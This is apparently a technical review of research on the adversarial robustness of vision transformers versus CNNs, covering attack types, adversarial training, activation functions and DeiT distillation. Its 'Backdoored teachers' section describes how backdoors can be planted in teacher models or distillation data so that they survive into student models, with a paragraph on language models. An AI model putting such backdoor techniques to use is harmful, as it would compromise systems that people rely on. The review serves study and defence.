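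This is consistent with the lead at radius 0.001, because a change of 0.001 in every colour value corresponds to 60 decibels, and Kim and colleagues report that their pattern breaks down above 45 to 50 decibels, where the typical change is around one brightness step. Above that range, the ResNets were weaker than all the transformers under the pixel attack, and the ViTs did about as well as the ResNets under the phase and magnitude attacks. Which architecture looks stronger therefore depends on both the kind of change and its size. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k also helped ViT-B below 45 decibels but made it more vulnerable above that level.

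Kim and colleagues then restricted the phase attack to particular frequencies. For ResNet50, shifting only the highest band worked better than shifting all frequencies. For ViT-B, the highest band worked worst and the unrestricted attack worked best, because it could reach the low and intermediate frequencies. Unlike the filter test, this experiment optimises the attack within the permitted band, so it is better evidence that ViT-B is less sensitive to fine detail.

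Another experiment combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these composites to the class of the image that supplied the phases and 0.3% to the class of the image that supplied the magnitudes. For ResNet50 the figures were 2.0% and 0.1%, and it assigned nearly all the composites to unrelated classes. ViT-B evidently gets much of its information from phase, which encodes the outlines and positions of objects. This lets it recognise images that ResNet50 misclassifies, but the phase attack can also exploit it.

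Kim and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. They moved an image in a straight line towards its adversarial version and tracked the model's internal features. For the pixel attack on ViT-B and Swin-B, the features changed direction abruptly, which makes it hard for an attacker to follow the gradient. For the phase attack, the features followed a nearly straight path. If this explanation is right, transformers appear robust to pixel attacks partly because those attacks are hard to optimise.

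### Pretrained models since 2025

Many current vision systems add a small classifier to a large transformer trained without labels, such as Meta's DINOv2. The developers of these transformers often describe them as robust. In the classification tests of *DINOv3* (2025), robustness means accuracy on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, drawings, and naturally difficult photographs, none of which contain perturbations computed by an attacker. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that DINOv2 held up well under blur, JPEG compression and greyscale conversion but collapsed under plain PGD. In *Robustness Tokens* (2025), an attack on the features of the small DINOv2 model reduced its classification accuracy to 0.0%.

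*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared ResNet50 with ViTs trained by the same self-supervised method, which removes one of the differences between public checkpoints. Which architecture was more robust depended on the method. With DINO, which trains a network to match a teacher's output for other views of the same image, ViT-B lost 42% of its clean accuracy on average under attack and ResNet50 lost 55%. With MoCo v3, which trains a network to represent views of one image similarly and different images differently, a ViT of about ResNet50's size lost 61% and ResNet50 lost 46%. ViT-B, with four times the parameters, lost 51%.

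In *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Parmar found little robustness in any of three large ViTs when pixels could change by one full brightness step. Under PGD, DINOv2-Giant kept 12.1% accuracy and the large MoCo v3 model kept 6.0%. Under AutoAttack, MoCo v3 was slightly ahead, with 3.9% against 3.3%. Removing one normalisation layer from the small classifier on top of MoCo v3 raised its PGD accuracy to 11.3%, so much of the apparent difference between the transformers came from a component outside them. On corrupted images, DINOv2-Giant was far better, with 78.7% against 48.8% for MoCo v3.

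*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Even with full access to the model, PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time against DINOv2-based detectors of AI-generated images. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features. However, these detectors only separate real images from generated ones, which is a very different task from choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

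## DeiT and ResNet trained with the same recipe

The public checkpoints that gave ViTs their lead at radius 0.001 differed in data, training and size as well as architecture. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tried to remove those differences by comparing DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, to ResNet-50, a CNN with about 25 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs. On clean images, DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

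To match the two networks, Bai and colleagues shortened DeiT's usual 300-epoch schedule and dropped random erasing, stochastic depth and repeated augmentation to avoid over-regularising it. They kept AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, as well as RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, because DeiT-S overfits without these three augmentations. They trained ResNet-50 with its traditional recipe of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate that drops tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularisation except weight decay. At this point the two networks matched in size, data, training duration and accuracy, but not in optimiser or augmentation.

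Under AutoAttack at radius 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. The test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, so sampling error is well under half a point and can't explain the 4.3-point gap between these two networks. That gap is far smaller than the 35-point gap between the public ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d. At radius 4/255, DeiT-S and ResNet-50 both fell to zero accuracy.

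### Adversarial training at 4/255

Bai and colleagues couldn't rank DeiT and ResNet when both scored zero, so they trained both networks adversarially with perturbations of up to 4/255. To save compute, they generated each training example with a single PGD step.

This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S collapsed to about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Bai and colleagues blamed the combination of strong augmentation and attack for making the training images too hard to learn from. They added an augmentation warm-up, gradually strengthening the augmentation over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion level from 1 to 9. DeiT-S then reached about 44% accuracy against the same attack.

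Bai and colleagues also tried swapping the recipes. With SGD, ResNet's schedule and no strong augmentation, DeiT-S trained stably, but its clean accuracy dropped from 66.5% to 59.9% and its accuracy under 100-step PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%. They attribute this to overfitting without augmentation and to widely varying gradient sizes in the attention layers, which AdamW can compensate for but SGD can't. ResNet-50 collapsed when they trained it with AdamW, and strong augmentation made its training unstable.

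One thing did carry over from DeiT to ResNet-50: the activation function, a simple nonlinear function that a network applies to individual values between its layers. ResNets normally use one called ReLU, and transformers use one called GELU. Bai and colleagues treat this choice as part of the transformer's recipe, although strictly it belongs to the architecture. These are the accuracies after adversarial training, in per cent:

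| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 34.19 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.98 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 41.03 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

ResNet-50 with ReLU trailed DeiT-S by nine points under AutoAttack, but matched it when using GELU instead. Changing the activation function therefore closed the gap in this experiment without adding attention.

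GELU's benefit also grew with attack strength, from 5.3 points under five PGD steps to 9.1 under AutoAttack. If GELU had only made gradients less useful to the attacker, stronger attacks should have narrowed the gap.

DeiT and ResNet tied under PGD, staying within a tenth of a point of each other at every number of steps. Some later accounts overstate this result. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a 2026 review of how transformers fail, summarises the matched comparison as showing that CNNs can match or even outperform ViTs under PGD. The comparison covered only small networks trained for 100 epochs with one-step attacks, a much lighter regime than later adversarial training used.

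### Why a smooth activation matters

The two functions are

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where Φ is the cumulative function of the normal distribution. They look alike when plotted, but they differ near zero. ReLU's slope is 0 for every negative input and 1 for every positive one. GELU's slope changes gradually: it is about 0.42 at an input of −0.1 and about 0.58 at 0.1.

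A gradient estimates how the loss will respond to a small change. When a unit's input is just below zero, ReLU passes no gradient through it, so the estimate omits that unit even though a tiny change would switch it on. A multi-step attack can correct for this by recomputing the gradient at each step, but a one-step attack relies on a single gradient. Adversarial training uses gradients twice in every update, first to change the pixels and then the weights. Poor gradients can therefore make the training examples too easy and the weight updates less effective.

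Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, measured the two effects separately. They trained ResNet-50 with one-step attacks at 4/255 and always used ReLU to compute the network's outputs. When computing gradients, however, they could replace ReLU's abrupt slope with the smooth curve $1/(1+e^{-10x})$. They did this for the attack, for the weight updates, for both or for neither, and tested the results with 200-step PGD:

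| Smooth gradients used for | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| The attack | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| The weight updates | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Both | 68.9 | 36.9 |

All four finished models are ordinary ReLU networks, so the improvement has to come from training. Better weight updates contributed more than stronger attacks.

Replacing ReLU altogether raised robust accuracy further, to 38.7% with Softplus, whose slope is the smooth curve above, and to 42.3% with SiLU, another smooth function. Both functions also give non-zero outputs for negative inputs, which might have caused the gain instead. To check, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that, like ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input. It reached 40.3%, so smoothness alone was enough for most of the gain.

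Adding computation to training was less effective. Using two attack steps instead of one raised the ReLU network's robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

The size of the benefit depends on the setting. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, GELU improved a ResNet-18 by only 0.7 points under AutoAttack, while SiLU and one other smooth function did significantly worse than ReLU. The exact tie between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on ImageNet might not recur with another dataset or network.

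### Texture patches and augmentation

Bai and colleagues tested their other attack, the Texture Patch Attack, on the networks without adversarial training. It covers parts of an image with adversarial patches made from a ready-made dictionary of textures. In the main test, the attack placed four patches, could alter at most 10% of the image, and succeeded if the network chose any wrong class. ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 47.7%.

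A 28-point lead looks like strong evidence for the transformer. But DeiT-S had trained with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, and ResNet-50 with none of them. Bai and colleagues therefore retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three:

| Network | Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
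| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, Mixup | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment, CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup, CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-50 | All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
| DeiT-S | All three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.4 points, slightly more than DeiT-S's original lead. This makes sense because CutMix trains a network to recognise an object when something unrelated covers part of the image, much as a texture patch does.

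More augmentation didn't always help. Combining Mixup with CutMix gave 39.8% accuracy under attack, well below CutMix alone. These differences barely showed in clean accuracy, which stayed between 75.7% and 77.5% while accuracy under attack ranged from 19.7% to 52.4%.

The best ResNet-50, trained with RandAugment and CutMix, beat DeiT-S by 4.7 points. With ten patches instead of four, it reached 34.5% and led by 5.6 points. However, it was the best of eight ResNets, compared with a single DeiT-S. The fairer comparison is between DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 that also used all three methods, which were less than a point apart.

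This result doesn't cover every kind of adversarial patch. DeiT can do worse than a comparable ResNet when an attacker optimises the patch's pixels using the model's gradients.

### How fair is a shared recipe?

Bai and colleagues shared as much of the recipe as they could, but the networks that tied under adversarial training used different optimisers and augmentation. With SGD and no strong augmentation for both, ResNet-50 with GELU kept 40.27% accuracy under 100-step PGD, while DeiT-S kept 31.9%. With AdamW for both, the transformer would have won because ResNet-50 collapsed. Letting each network keep the optimiser and augmentation that suited it was probably more informative, but it means the recipe was only partly the same.

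Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to this kind of matching because they argue that training two architectures as similarly as possible can hurt the performance of one. They say that cutting DeiT's schedule and regularisation made it underperform significantly. Bai and colleagues' results support this. When they trained both models with DeiT's normal 300-epoch recipe, DeiT-S reached 79.9% clean accuracy, 3.1 points more than in the matched comparison, while ResNet-50 gained only 1.2 points.

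Pinto and colleagues also distrust parameter counts as a measure of size. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number of parameters, but ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation per image because it cuts the image into smaller patches. Pinto and colleagues instead kept the standard training recipes and compared strong models of each kind, including Swin and ConvNeXt, and found no overall winner. Their tests covered unusual images and the reliability of the models' confidence, but not adversarial attacks. Their approach suits someone choosing a model, but it is less suited to finding causes because it brings back the differences in training that Bai and colleagues tried to remove.

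Even a completely shared recipe can favour one side. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, then trained both networks with each. Clean accuracy came out as follows, in per cent:

| Network | Recipe tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

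Each network outperformed the other when trained with its own recipe. Wightman and colleagues didn't test attacks, but the same problem applies to robust accuracy. If an architecture's effect depends on the recipe, a comparison under one shared recipe measures the difference only under that recipe. Two later results listed in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) may also depend on the recipe. Mo and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers aren't necessarily more robust than CNNs after standard training, while Dingeto and Kim made ViTs more robust than CNNs in 2024 by adding a new regularisation method.

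Using two networks to represent two families creates a further problem. Bai and colleagues also tested unusual images that no attacker had altered, such as corrupted or stylised photographs. DeiT-S stayed well ahead of ResNet-50 on these images under every recipe they tried, and they credited self-attention. Two of them later helped to overturn that explanation in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues trained every model with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe and gave CNNs three features inspired by transformers: a first layer that cuts the image into squares, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. The redesigned CNNs matched or beat DeiT-S on such images without attention. Wang and colleagues ran no attacks, but their result resembles the one with GELU, because in both cases a lead that seemed to belong to transformers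 came from parts that a CNN can also use.

### RobustART's opposite verdict

In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) introduced the RobustART benchmark, which includes 49 hand-designed architectures. Like Bai and colleagues, they criticised earlier comparisons as unfair and aligned the training settings, but they disagreed with them on both adversarial attacks and other difficult images. They concluded that transformers are more robust than CNNs to adversarial attacks, and they ranked CNNs higher on corrupted and naturally difficult images.

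The two studies held different things equal:

| | Bai and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 100 | 100 |
| Optimiser | SGD for the CNN, AdamW for the transformer | SGD for most CNNs, AdamW for transformers |
| Augmentation | Strong for DeiT-S; varied for ResNet-50 | Light for all |
| Clean accuracy | Nearly equal | Up to the model |
| Main basis of the verdict on small pixel changes | Adversarially trained models at 4/255 | Ordinary models, mainly at 0.5/255 |
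| Images counted | All | Those classified correctly before the attack |

Light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) put the transformers at a disadvantage on clean images, where ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.3%. With a DeiT-style recipe, ViT-B/16 reached 75.1%.

Such a comparison is harder to interpret when the scores count only images that a model classified correctly before the attack. Tang and colleagues report a worst-case score, the share of these images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack in their set. At the smallest radii, ViT-B/16 scored 22.3% with light augmentation and 18.7% with the DeiT-style recipe. As shares of all test images, these scores are 14.8% and 14.0%. Most of the apparent loss of robustness arises because the model trained with the DeiT-style recipe classified more images correctly before the attack.

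The way images were counted doesn't fully explain the transformers' lead. WideResNet-101-2, a large CNN, had a worst-case score of 9.6%. Whatever its clean accuracy, it classified at most 9.6% of all images correctly under attack, well below ViT-B/16's 14.8%.

The radius explains more of the disagreement. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the smallest radius was 0.5/255, half a brightness step. At 2/255, ViT-B/16's worst-case score was already below 0.1%. Under PGD, the DeiT models beat the ResNeXt models, a family of CNNs closely related to ResNet, at 0.5/255 but lost to them at 2/255. Bai and colleagues also found the transformer ahead at a tiny radius, by 22.1% to 17.8%. The two studies therefore agree that transformers do better when the models are ordinary and the changes are very small. Bai and colleagues based their verdict of equality on adversarially trained models,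 at a radius where ordinary ones fail completely.

Tang and colleagues trained some models adversarially, with 20-step PGD at 8/255, and reported that transformers benefited more. ViT-B/16 gained more robustness than ResNet-50 and lost less clean accuracy, falling from 66.6% to 60.1% while ResNet-50 fell from 76.3% to 57.8%. But ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, and the standard versions of the two networks use different activation functions, a difference that accounted for DeiT-S's lead in the matched experiment. Both studies found it difficult to combine adversarial training with DeiT-style augmentation. When Tang and colleagues tried it with standard adversarial training, ViT-B/16 failed to converge.

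## What distillation from a CNN teacher does to DeiT

The comparisons with ResNet tested DeiT's augmentation. The effect of the CNN teacher is easier to isolate because all three sizes of DeiT have been trained both with and without one. The two versions of each size differ only in the distillation token, its output head and the teacher's labels.

Shao and colleagues attacked all three pairs, using 1,000 images for each test. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the radius after the name of the attack:

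| Model | Clean | PGD 0.001 | PGD 0.003 | PGD 0.005 | AutoAttack 0.001 | AutoAttack 0.003 | AutoAttack 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.3 | 36.8 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 23.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-Ti, distilled | 74.4 | 40.6 | 5.7 | 0.7 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-S | 77.7 | 48.9 | 17.6 | 7.1 | 30.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 79.3 | 52.4 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 43.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| DeiT-B | 81.3 | 46.6 | 14.3 | 6.0 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
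| DeiT-B, distilled | 81.8 | 55.6 | 17.7 | 4.5 | 42.7 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

Under AutoAttack at 0.001, distillation raised accuracy by 7.7 points for the tiny model, 12.9 for the small one and 22.3 for the base one. The test used 1,000 images, so chance could explain a gap of about four points. Clean accuracy rose by at most 2.1 points, which explains little of the gains under attack. Distilled DeiT-B did slightly better than the ViT-B/16 pre-trained on 14 million images, which scored 39.8%.

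*How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (Shao, Yi and colleagues, 2021) lists DeiT-S without a teacher at 0.4% under AutoAttack at 0.001, which conflicts with the 30.2% in the table above. The 0.4% figure is probably an error, because the same row gives a clean accuracy of 80.1%, while the paper's PGD results for DeiT-S give 77.7% and match the table.

### Why PGD and the certificates disagree with AutoAttack

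PGD reverses the ranking at larger radii. At 0.005, all three distilled models did worse than their counterparts. DeiT-S classified 71 of the 1,000 images correctly and its distilled version only 43. Under AutoAttack at the same radius, DeiT-S classified none correctly and the distilled version 2. Nearly all the images that withstood PGD therefore had adversarial examples within the radius that PGD failed to find. The PGD ranking at 0.005 reflects how often the attack fails on each model rather than how robust the model is.

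The same weakness appears at 0.001. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the undistilled tiny, small and base models by 13.4, 18.7 and 26.2 points, but lowered the accuracy of the distilled models by only 9.5, 9.3 and 12.9 points. PGD overstated the robustness of the undistilled models more, so AutoAttack gives a better measure of the teacher's effect.

DeiT-S also had higher certified accuracy without a teacher. With randomized smoothing, it reached 63.5% at a Euclidean radius of 0.1, compared with 60.7% for distilled DeiT-S. The distilled model stayed two to four points behind at every radius up to 0.8. All the figures for this pair are multiples of 0.04%, which suggests 2,500 test images. At that sample size, the 2.8-point gap at radius 0.1 is only about twice its standard error.

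These certificates apply to each model combined with its denoiser and vote, and the robustness of that system can differ a lot from that of the bare model AutoAttack tested. Undistilled DeiT-S had a certified accuracy of 49.5% at a radius of 0.4, which covers every change of up to 0.001 per colour value, but the bare model's accuracy was only 30.2% under AutoAttack with changes of that size. Distillation may have made DeiT-S slightly less suited to smoothing while making the bare model harder to fool.

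### A second set of paired results

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, compared DeiT with its distilled version on 300 images. Their attack picks the pixels or input patches where the loss has the steepest gradient and changes only those. Some of their tests allow any change to the chosen pixels, while others limit it to one brightness step. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

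| What the attacker may change | DeiT | DeiT, distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 85.7 | 87.7 |
| 256 scattered pixels, without limit | 4.7 | 15.0 |
| One input patch, without limit | 17.3 | 17.9 |
| One input patch, by one step | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| Two input patches, by one step | 46.8 | 54.2 |
| Five input patches, by one step | 6.3 | 16.6 |

The distilled model did clearly better than the undistilled one against changes to scattered pixels and small changes to five patches. Joshi and colleagues also conclude that distillation improves robustness to a single repainted patch, but they base this on DeiT's lead over ViT, whose training differs in other ways too. On that attack, the distilled and undistilled DeiT models differ by two images. All of these attacks rely on gradients, so they could be weak against the undistilled model, as PGD was.

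### Possible causes of the gain

The extra output head is one candidate. Touvron and colleagues add the probabilities from the two heads, so an attacker has to lower the true class in their sum. If $p_c$ and $p_d$ are the probabilities that the class head and the distillation head give to the true label, the gradient of the combined loss is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{p_c \nabla_x \log p_c + p_d \nabla_x \log p_d}{p_c + p_d}$$

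The head that still favours the true label has more influence on the gradient. If one head fails early, the attack concentrates on the other, so the second head should help only to the extent that different changes to the image fool each head. The two heads are very similar on clean images. Touvron and colleagues found that they chose different classes for only 5.0% of images, and that their final tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means the same direction.

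No one has tested whether the heads differ more under attack. Shao and colleagues attacked only the complete models. Touvron and colleagues also trained a DeiT-B on the teacher's hard labels with no distillation token, which reached 83.0% clean accuracy. Running AutoAttack on that model would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the second head.

Distillation might also change the gradients or the scale of the loss. Comparing PGD with AutoAttack partly tests this, and PGD missed more adversarial examples in the undistilled models. The reason is unknown, because Shao and colleagues report only AutoAttack's combined result, not the results of its four component attacks. A simple difference in confidence doesn't fit the results. Distillation could make the model more confident, because the teacher's hard label is a single class even when Mixup or CutMix has combined two images.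 But extreme confidence weakens PGD by shrinking the gradient, and PGD was weaker against the models trained without a teacher.

Finally, DeiT may take over features from the CNN. Touvron and colleagues found that an undistilled DeiT-B classified 13.3% of images differently from a RegNetY, a CNN from the teacher's family. With distillation, the difference fell to 10.2%, or 10.0% using the distillation head alone. The student's decisions on clean images therefore become more like a CNN's. However, public CNNs were easier to fool than DeiT at radius 0.001, so copying their features should reduce robustness at that radius.

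This explanation is untested under attack. Shao and colleagues' frequency experiment, which showed that CNNs are sensitive to fine-grained changes, didn't include DeiT. Touvron and colleagues trained a DeiT-B with another DeiT-B as its teacher, and it reached 81.9% clean accuracy, against 83.1% with the default CNN teacher. Attacking both students would show whether the gain requires a CNN teacher or just a teacher of any kind.

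### Attacks computed on the teacher

If a student copies its teacher's decision boundaries, adversarial examples computed on the teacher should fool the student more often. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this on ImageNet. They attacked the teacher, kept the images that fooled it, and gave them to two students with the same architecture, one distilled from the teacher and one trained without it.

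Attacks computed on a ResNet50 teacher fooled a ResNet18 student 44.2% of the time when the student had trained alone and 48% to 52% of the time after distillation, depending on the method. Two pairs involving VGG networks showed the same pattern. The effect was specific to the teacher, because attacks computed on an unrelated ResNet18 fooled the distilled VGG students about as often as those trained alone. Distillation made no clear difference when the teacher was ViT-B/32 and the student was ResNet18.

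Ojha and colleagues didn't test a CNN teacher with a transformer student, which is DeiT's case. Their methods also gave the student more information than DeiT gets, either the teacher's full class probabilities or its internal features. They illustrate why this matters with a linear classifier. A student that must match the teacher's exact scores on enough independent examples has to satisfy

$$w_s^\top x_i + b_s = w_t^\top x_i + b_t \quad \text{for every } i$$

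where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of the student ($s$) and the teacher ($t$). The only solution is $w_s = w_t$ and $b_s = b_t$, so the student has all of the teacher's adversarial examples. A student that has to match only the labels needs its scores to have the right sign, and many different boundaries achieve that. DeiT's hard labels are of this less informative kind, although seeing each image in many altered versions gives the student more information about where the teacher's boundary lies.

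Two other studies are less directly relevant. Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022), in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, found that attacks on the original DeiT transferred well to distilled DeiT, and suggested that the student depended on its teacher's probabilities. But distilled DeiT's default teacher is a CNN, not the original DeiT, so the result probably shows only that two similar transformers share weaknesses. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) uses distillation to build an attacker's source model. Students trained by several CNN teachers, such as ResNet and DenseNet, produced adversarial examples that transferred to an unseen model about as well as or better than those from larger ensembles of teachers. No study appears to have tested whether attacks on RegNetY fool distilled DeiT more often than undistilled DeiT.

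### Robust and shape-biased teachers

DeiT's default teacher had no adversarial training. Early work on small CNNs suggested that students could inherit a teacher's robustness even when distilled only on clean images. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), students of an adversarially trained ResNet18 acquired most of the teacher's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, while students of an ordinary ResNet18 were not robust.

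This didn't carry over to ImageNet. Shao, Yi and colleagues used a ResNet50 adversarially trained at 4/255 to teach a ResNet18 in the standard way, by matching class probabilities. Under PGD at 0.003, the teacher kept 59.4% accuracy and the student 1.5%, slightly less than the 2.0% of a ResNet18 without a teacher. Standard distillation matches outputs only at the training images and leaves open how quickly the student's outputs change around them. Shao, Yi and colleagues therefore added a term that also matches the gradients with respect to the pixels:

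$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f_s(x), y) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f_t(x), y)\big\|_2$$

Here $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the student and the teacher, and λ is the term's weight. With this term, the ResNet18's accuracy under the same attack rose to 37.5%, although its clean accuracy was only 54.2%.

They also used the robust ResNet50 to fine-tune a pre-trained ViT-S/16 with this method, which is the closest test to a DeiT with a robust teacher. Under AutoAttack at 0.003, the ViT's accuracy rose from 6.0% to 32.6%, and its clean accuracy stayed at about 77.7%. At 0.01, its accuracy was only 1.1%, compared with the teacher's 30.0%. A CNN can therefore make a transformer more robust to very small changes, but this student had no distillation token and learned from the teacher's probabilities and gradients, which DeiT's hard labels don't contain. Their proof that a perfect student is at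 least as robust as its teacher also assumes that networks are linear in small regions, which isn't exactly true of transformers with GELU and softmax attention.

Later research complicates the choice of teacher. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) combines CNN and ViT teachers because attacks often fail to transfer between them, and notes that earlier work on robust distillation had focused mainly on CNNs. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness, some of which did worse than networks trained adversarially without a teacher. The paper links a student's robustness to how often attacks computed on the student also fool the teacher. Replacing RegNetY with the most robust CNN available might therefore not give the most robust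 DeiT.

DeiT does pick up part of a CNN teacher's preference for shape over texture. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) replaced the distillation token with a "shape token" that learned from a ResNet50 trained on stylised images, which lack the original textures. They measured shape bias as the fraction of correct decisions that follow an object's shape instead of its texture. In the small model, the shape token had a shape bias of 0.47 and the class token 0.39. The two tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the class and distillation tokens of ordinary distilled DeiT-S. However, the shape token was less accurate on ImageNet, at 67.7% compared with 75.3% for the class token.

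Increasing shape bias did not improve adversarial robustness. Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT and ResNet50 models trained directly on stylised images were more vulnerable to adversarial patches, FGSM and PGD than models trained on ordinary images. They attribute this to a trade-off between shape bias and robustness. But they trained the stylised DeiT models without augmentation, label smoothing or Mixup, which could also explain the DeiT result. These experiments concern direct training, so they don't establish how robust the models with a distilled shape token are.

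### Backdoored teachers

A teacher downloaded from a public library could contain a backdoor. On clean images, a well-made backdoored teacher chooses almost the same classes as a clean one, so the hard labels used to train DeiT should reveal little about the backdoor. Soft distillation could pass on more, because the trigger's effect might show in the probabilities the teacher assigns to the other classes. These are inferences from how the labels work, and there appears to be no published test of them on DeiT.

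Attackers can, however, design a backdoor to survive distillation. *BackWeak* (2025) considers an attacker who publishes a teacher for image classification without knowing which distillation method the victim will use on private data. The backdoor therefore has to be part of what students learn from the teacher. The paper also requires a weak trigger, which has almost no effect on a model without the backdoor, because a strong trigger could act as an ordinary adversarial perturbation and fool the student even if no backdoor had passed to it.

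The clearest evidence that such backdoors can reach a transformer student comes from language models. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), the attacker selects triggers using a dataset similar to the one the victim is likely to use for distillation. The backdoors transferred strongly to students, even those distilled on datasets the attacker hadn't anticipated. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) sets up a test of whether a backdoor can pass through unrelated material such as number sequences. It compares students that train on the teacher's sampled text with students that match its full output distribution, which is close to the difference between hard and soft labels in DeiT. Successful attacks on language models don't show that DeiT is vulnerable, because a language model's student learns from long sequences of outputs, while DeiT gets one class per image.

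A clean teacher doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, poisoned the images used for distillation and left the teacher untouched. The attacker adds a trigger to images and alters them, for instance with an adversarial perturbation, so that the clean teacher assigns them to the target class. The student then learns to associate the trigger with that class. In DeiT, the distillation head would train on the attacker's label for such an image, while the class head would still train on the dataset's label. It is an open question which label the sum of the two heads' outputs would follow.

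## One adversarial patch: why attention can make a transformer easier to fool

Bai and colleagues found that an adversarially trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 withstood small changes to every pixel equally well once both used GELU. Networks of these sizes differ much more when the attacker can repaint only one small square of the image. Gu and colleagues tested this by comparing DeiT-small with ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18 in a 2021 preprint, revised in 2022. They trained all four networks on ImageNet with the full DeiT recipe but no CNN teacher. Clean accuracy was 79.9% for DeiT-small and 78.8% for ResNet50, and 72.2% for DeiT-tiny and 69.4% for ResNet18.

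Their attack optimises the pixels of one input patch for 10,000 gradient steps, with no limit on the colours. For comparison, the researchers also applied 15 common kinds of damage, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen input patches. The fooling rates, in per cent, count only images that both networks in a pair classified correctly beforehand:

| Network | 96 patches damaged | All 196 damaged | 1 patch repainted | 2 repainted | 4 repainted |
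|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 7.4 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |
| ResNet18 | 31.6 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 14.6 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 |

Adversarial changes to one square patch of an image fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50, and changes to two patches fooled it on nearly every image. Under natural corruption, DeiT-small was the more robust of the two. Both models were trained with a recipe that Touvron and colleagues had tuned for DeiT. Any bias in that recipe should have helped the transformers, which makes the adversarial result more convincing.

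The ranking also held when the attacker had to produce one particular wrong class, chosen at random for each image. This harder attack succeeded on 24.9% of images against DeiT-small and 7.4% against ResNet50. Successful attacks took an average of 294 steps on DeiT-small and 455 on ResNet50.

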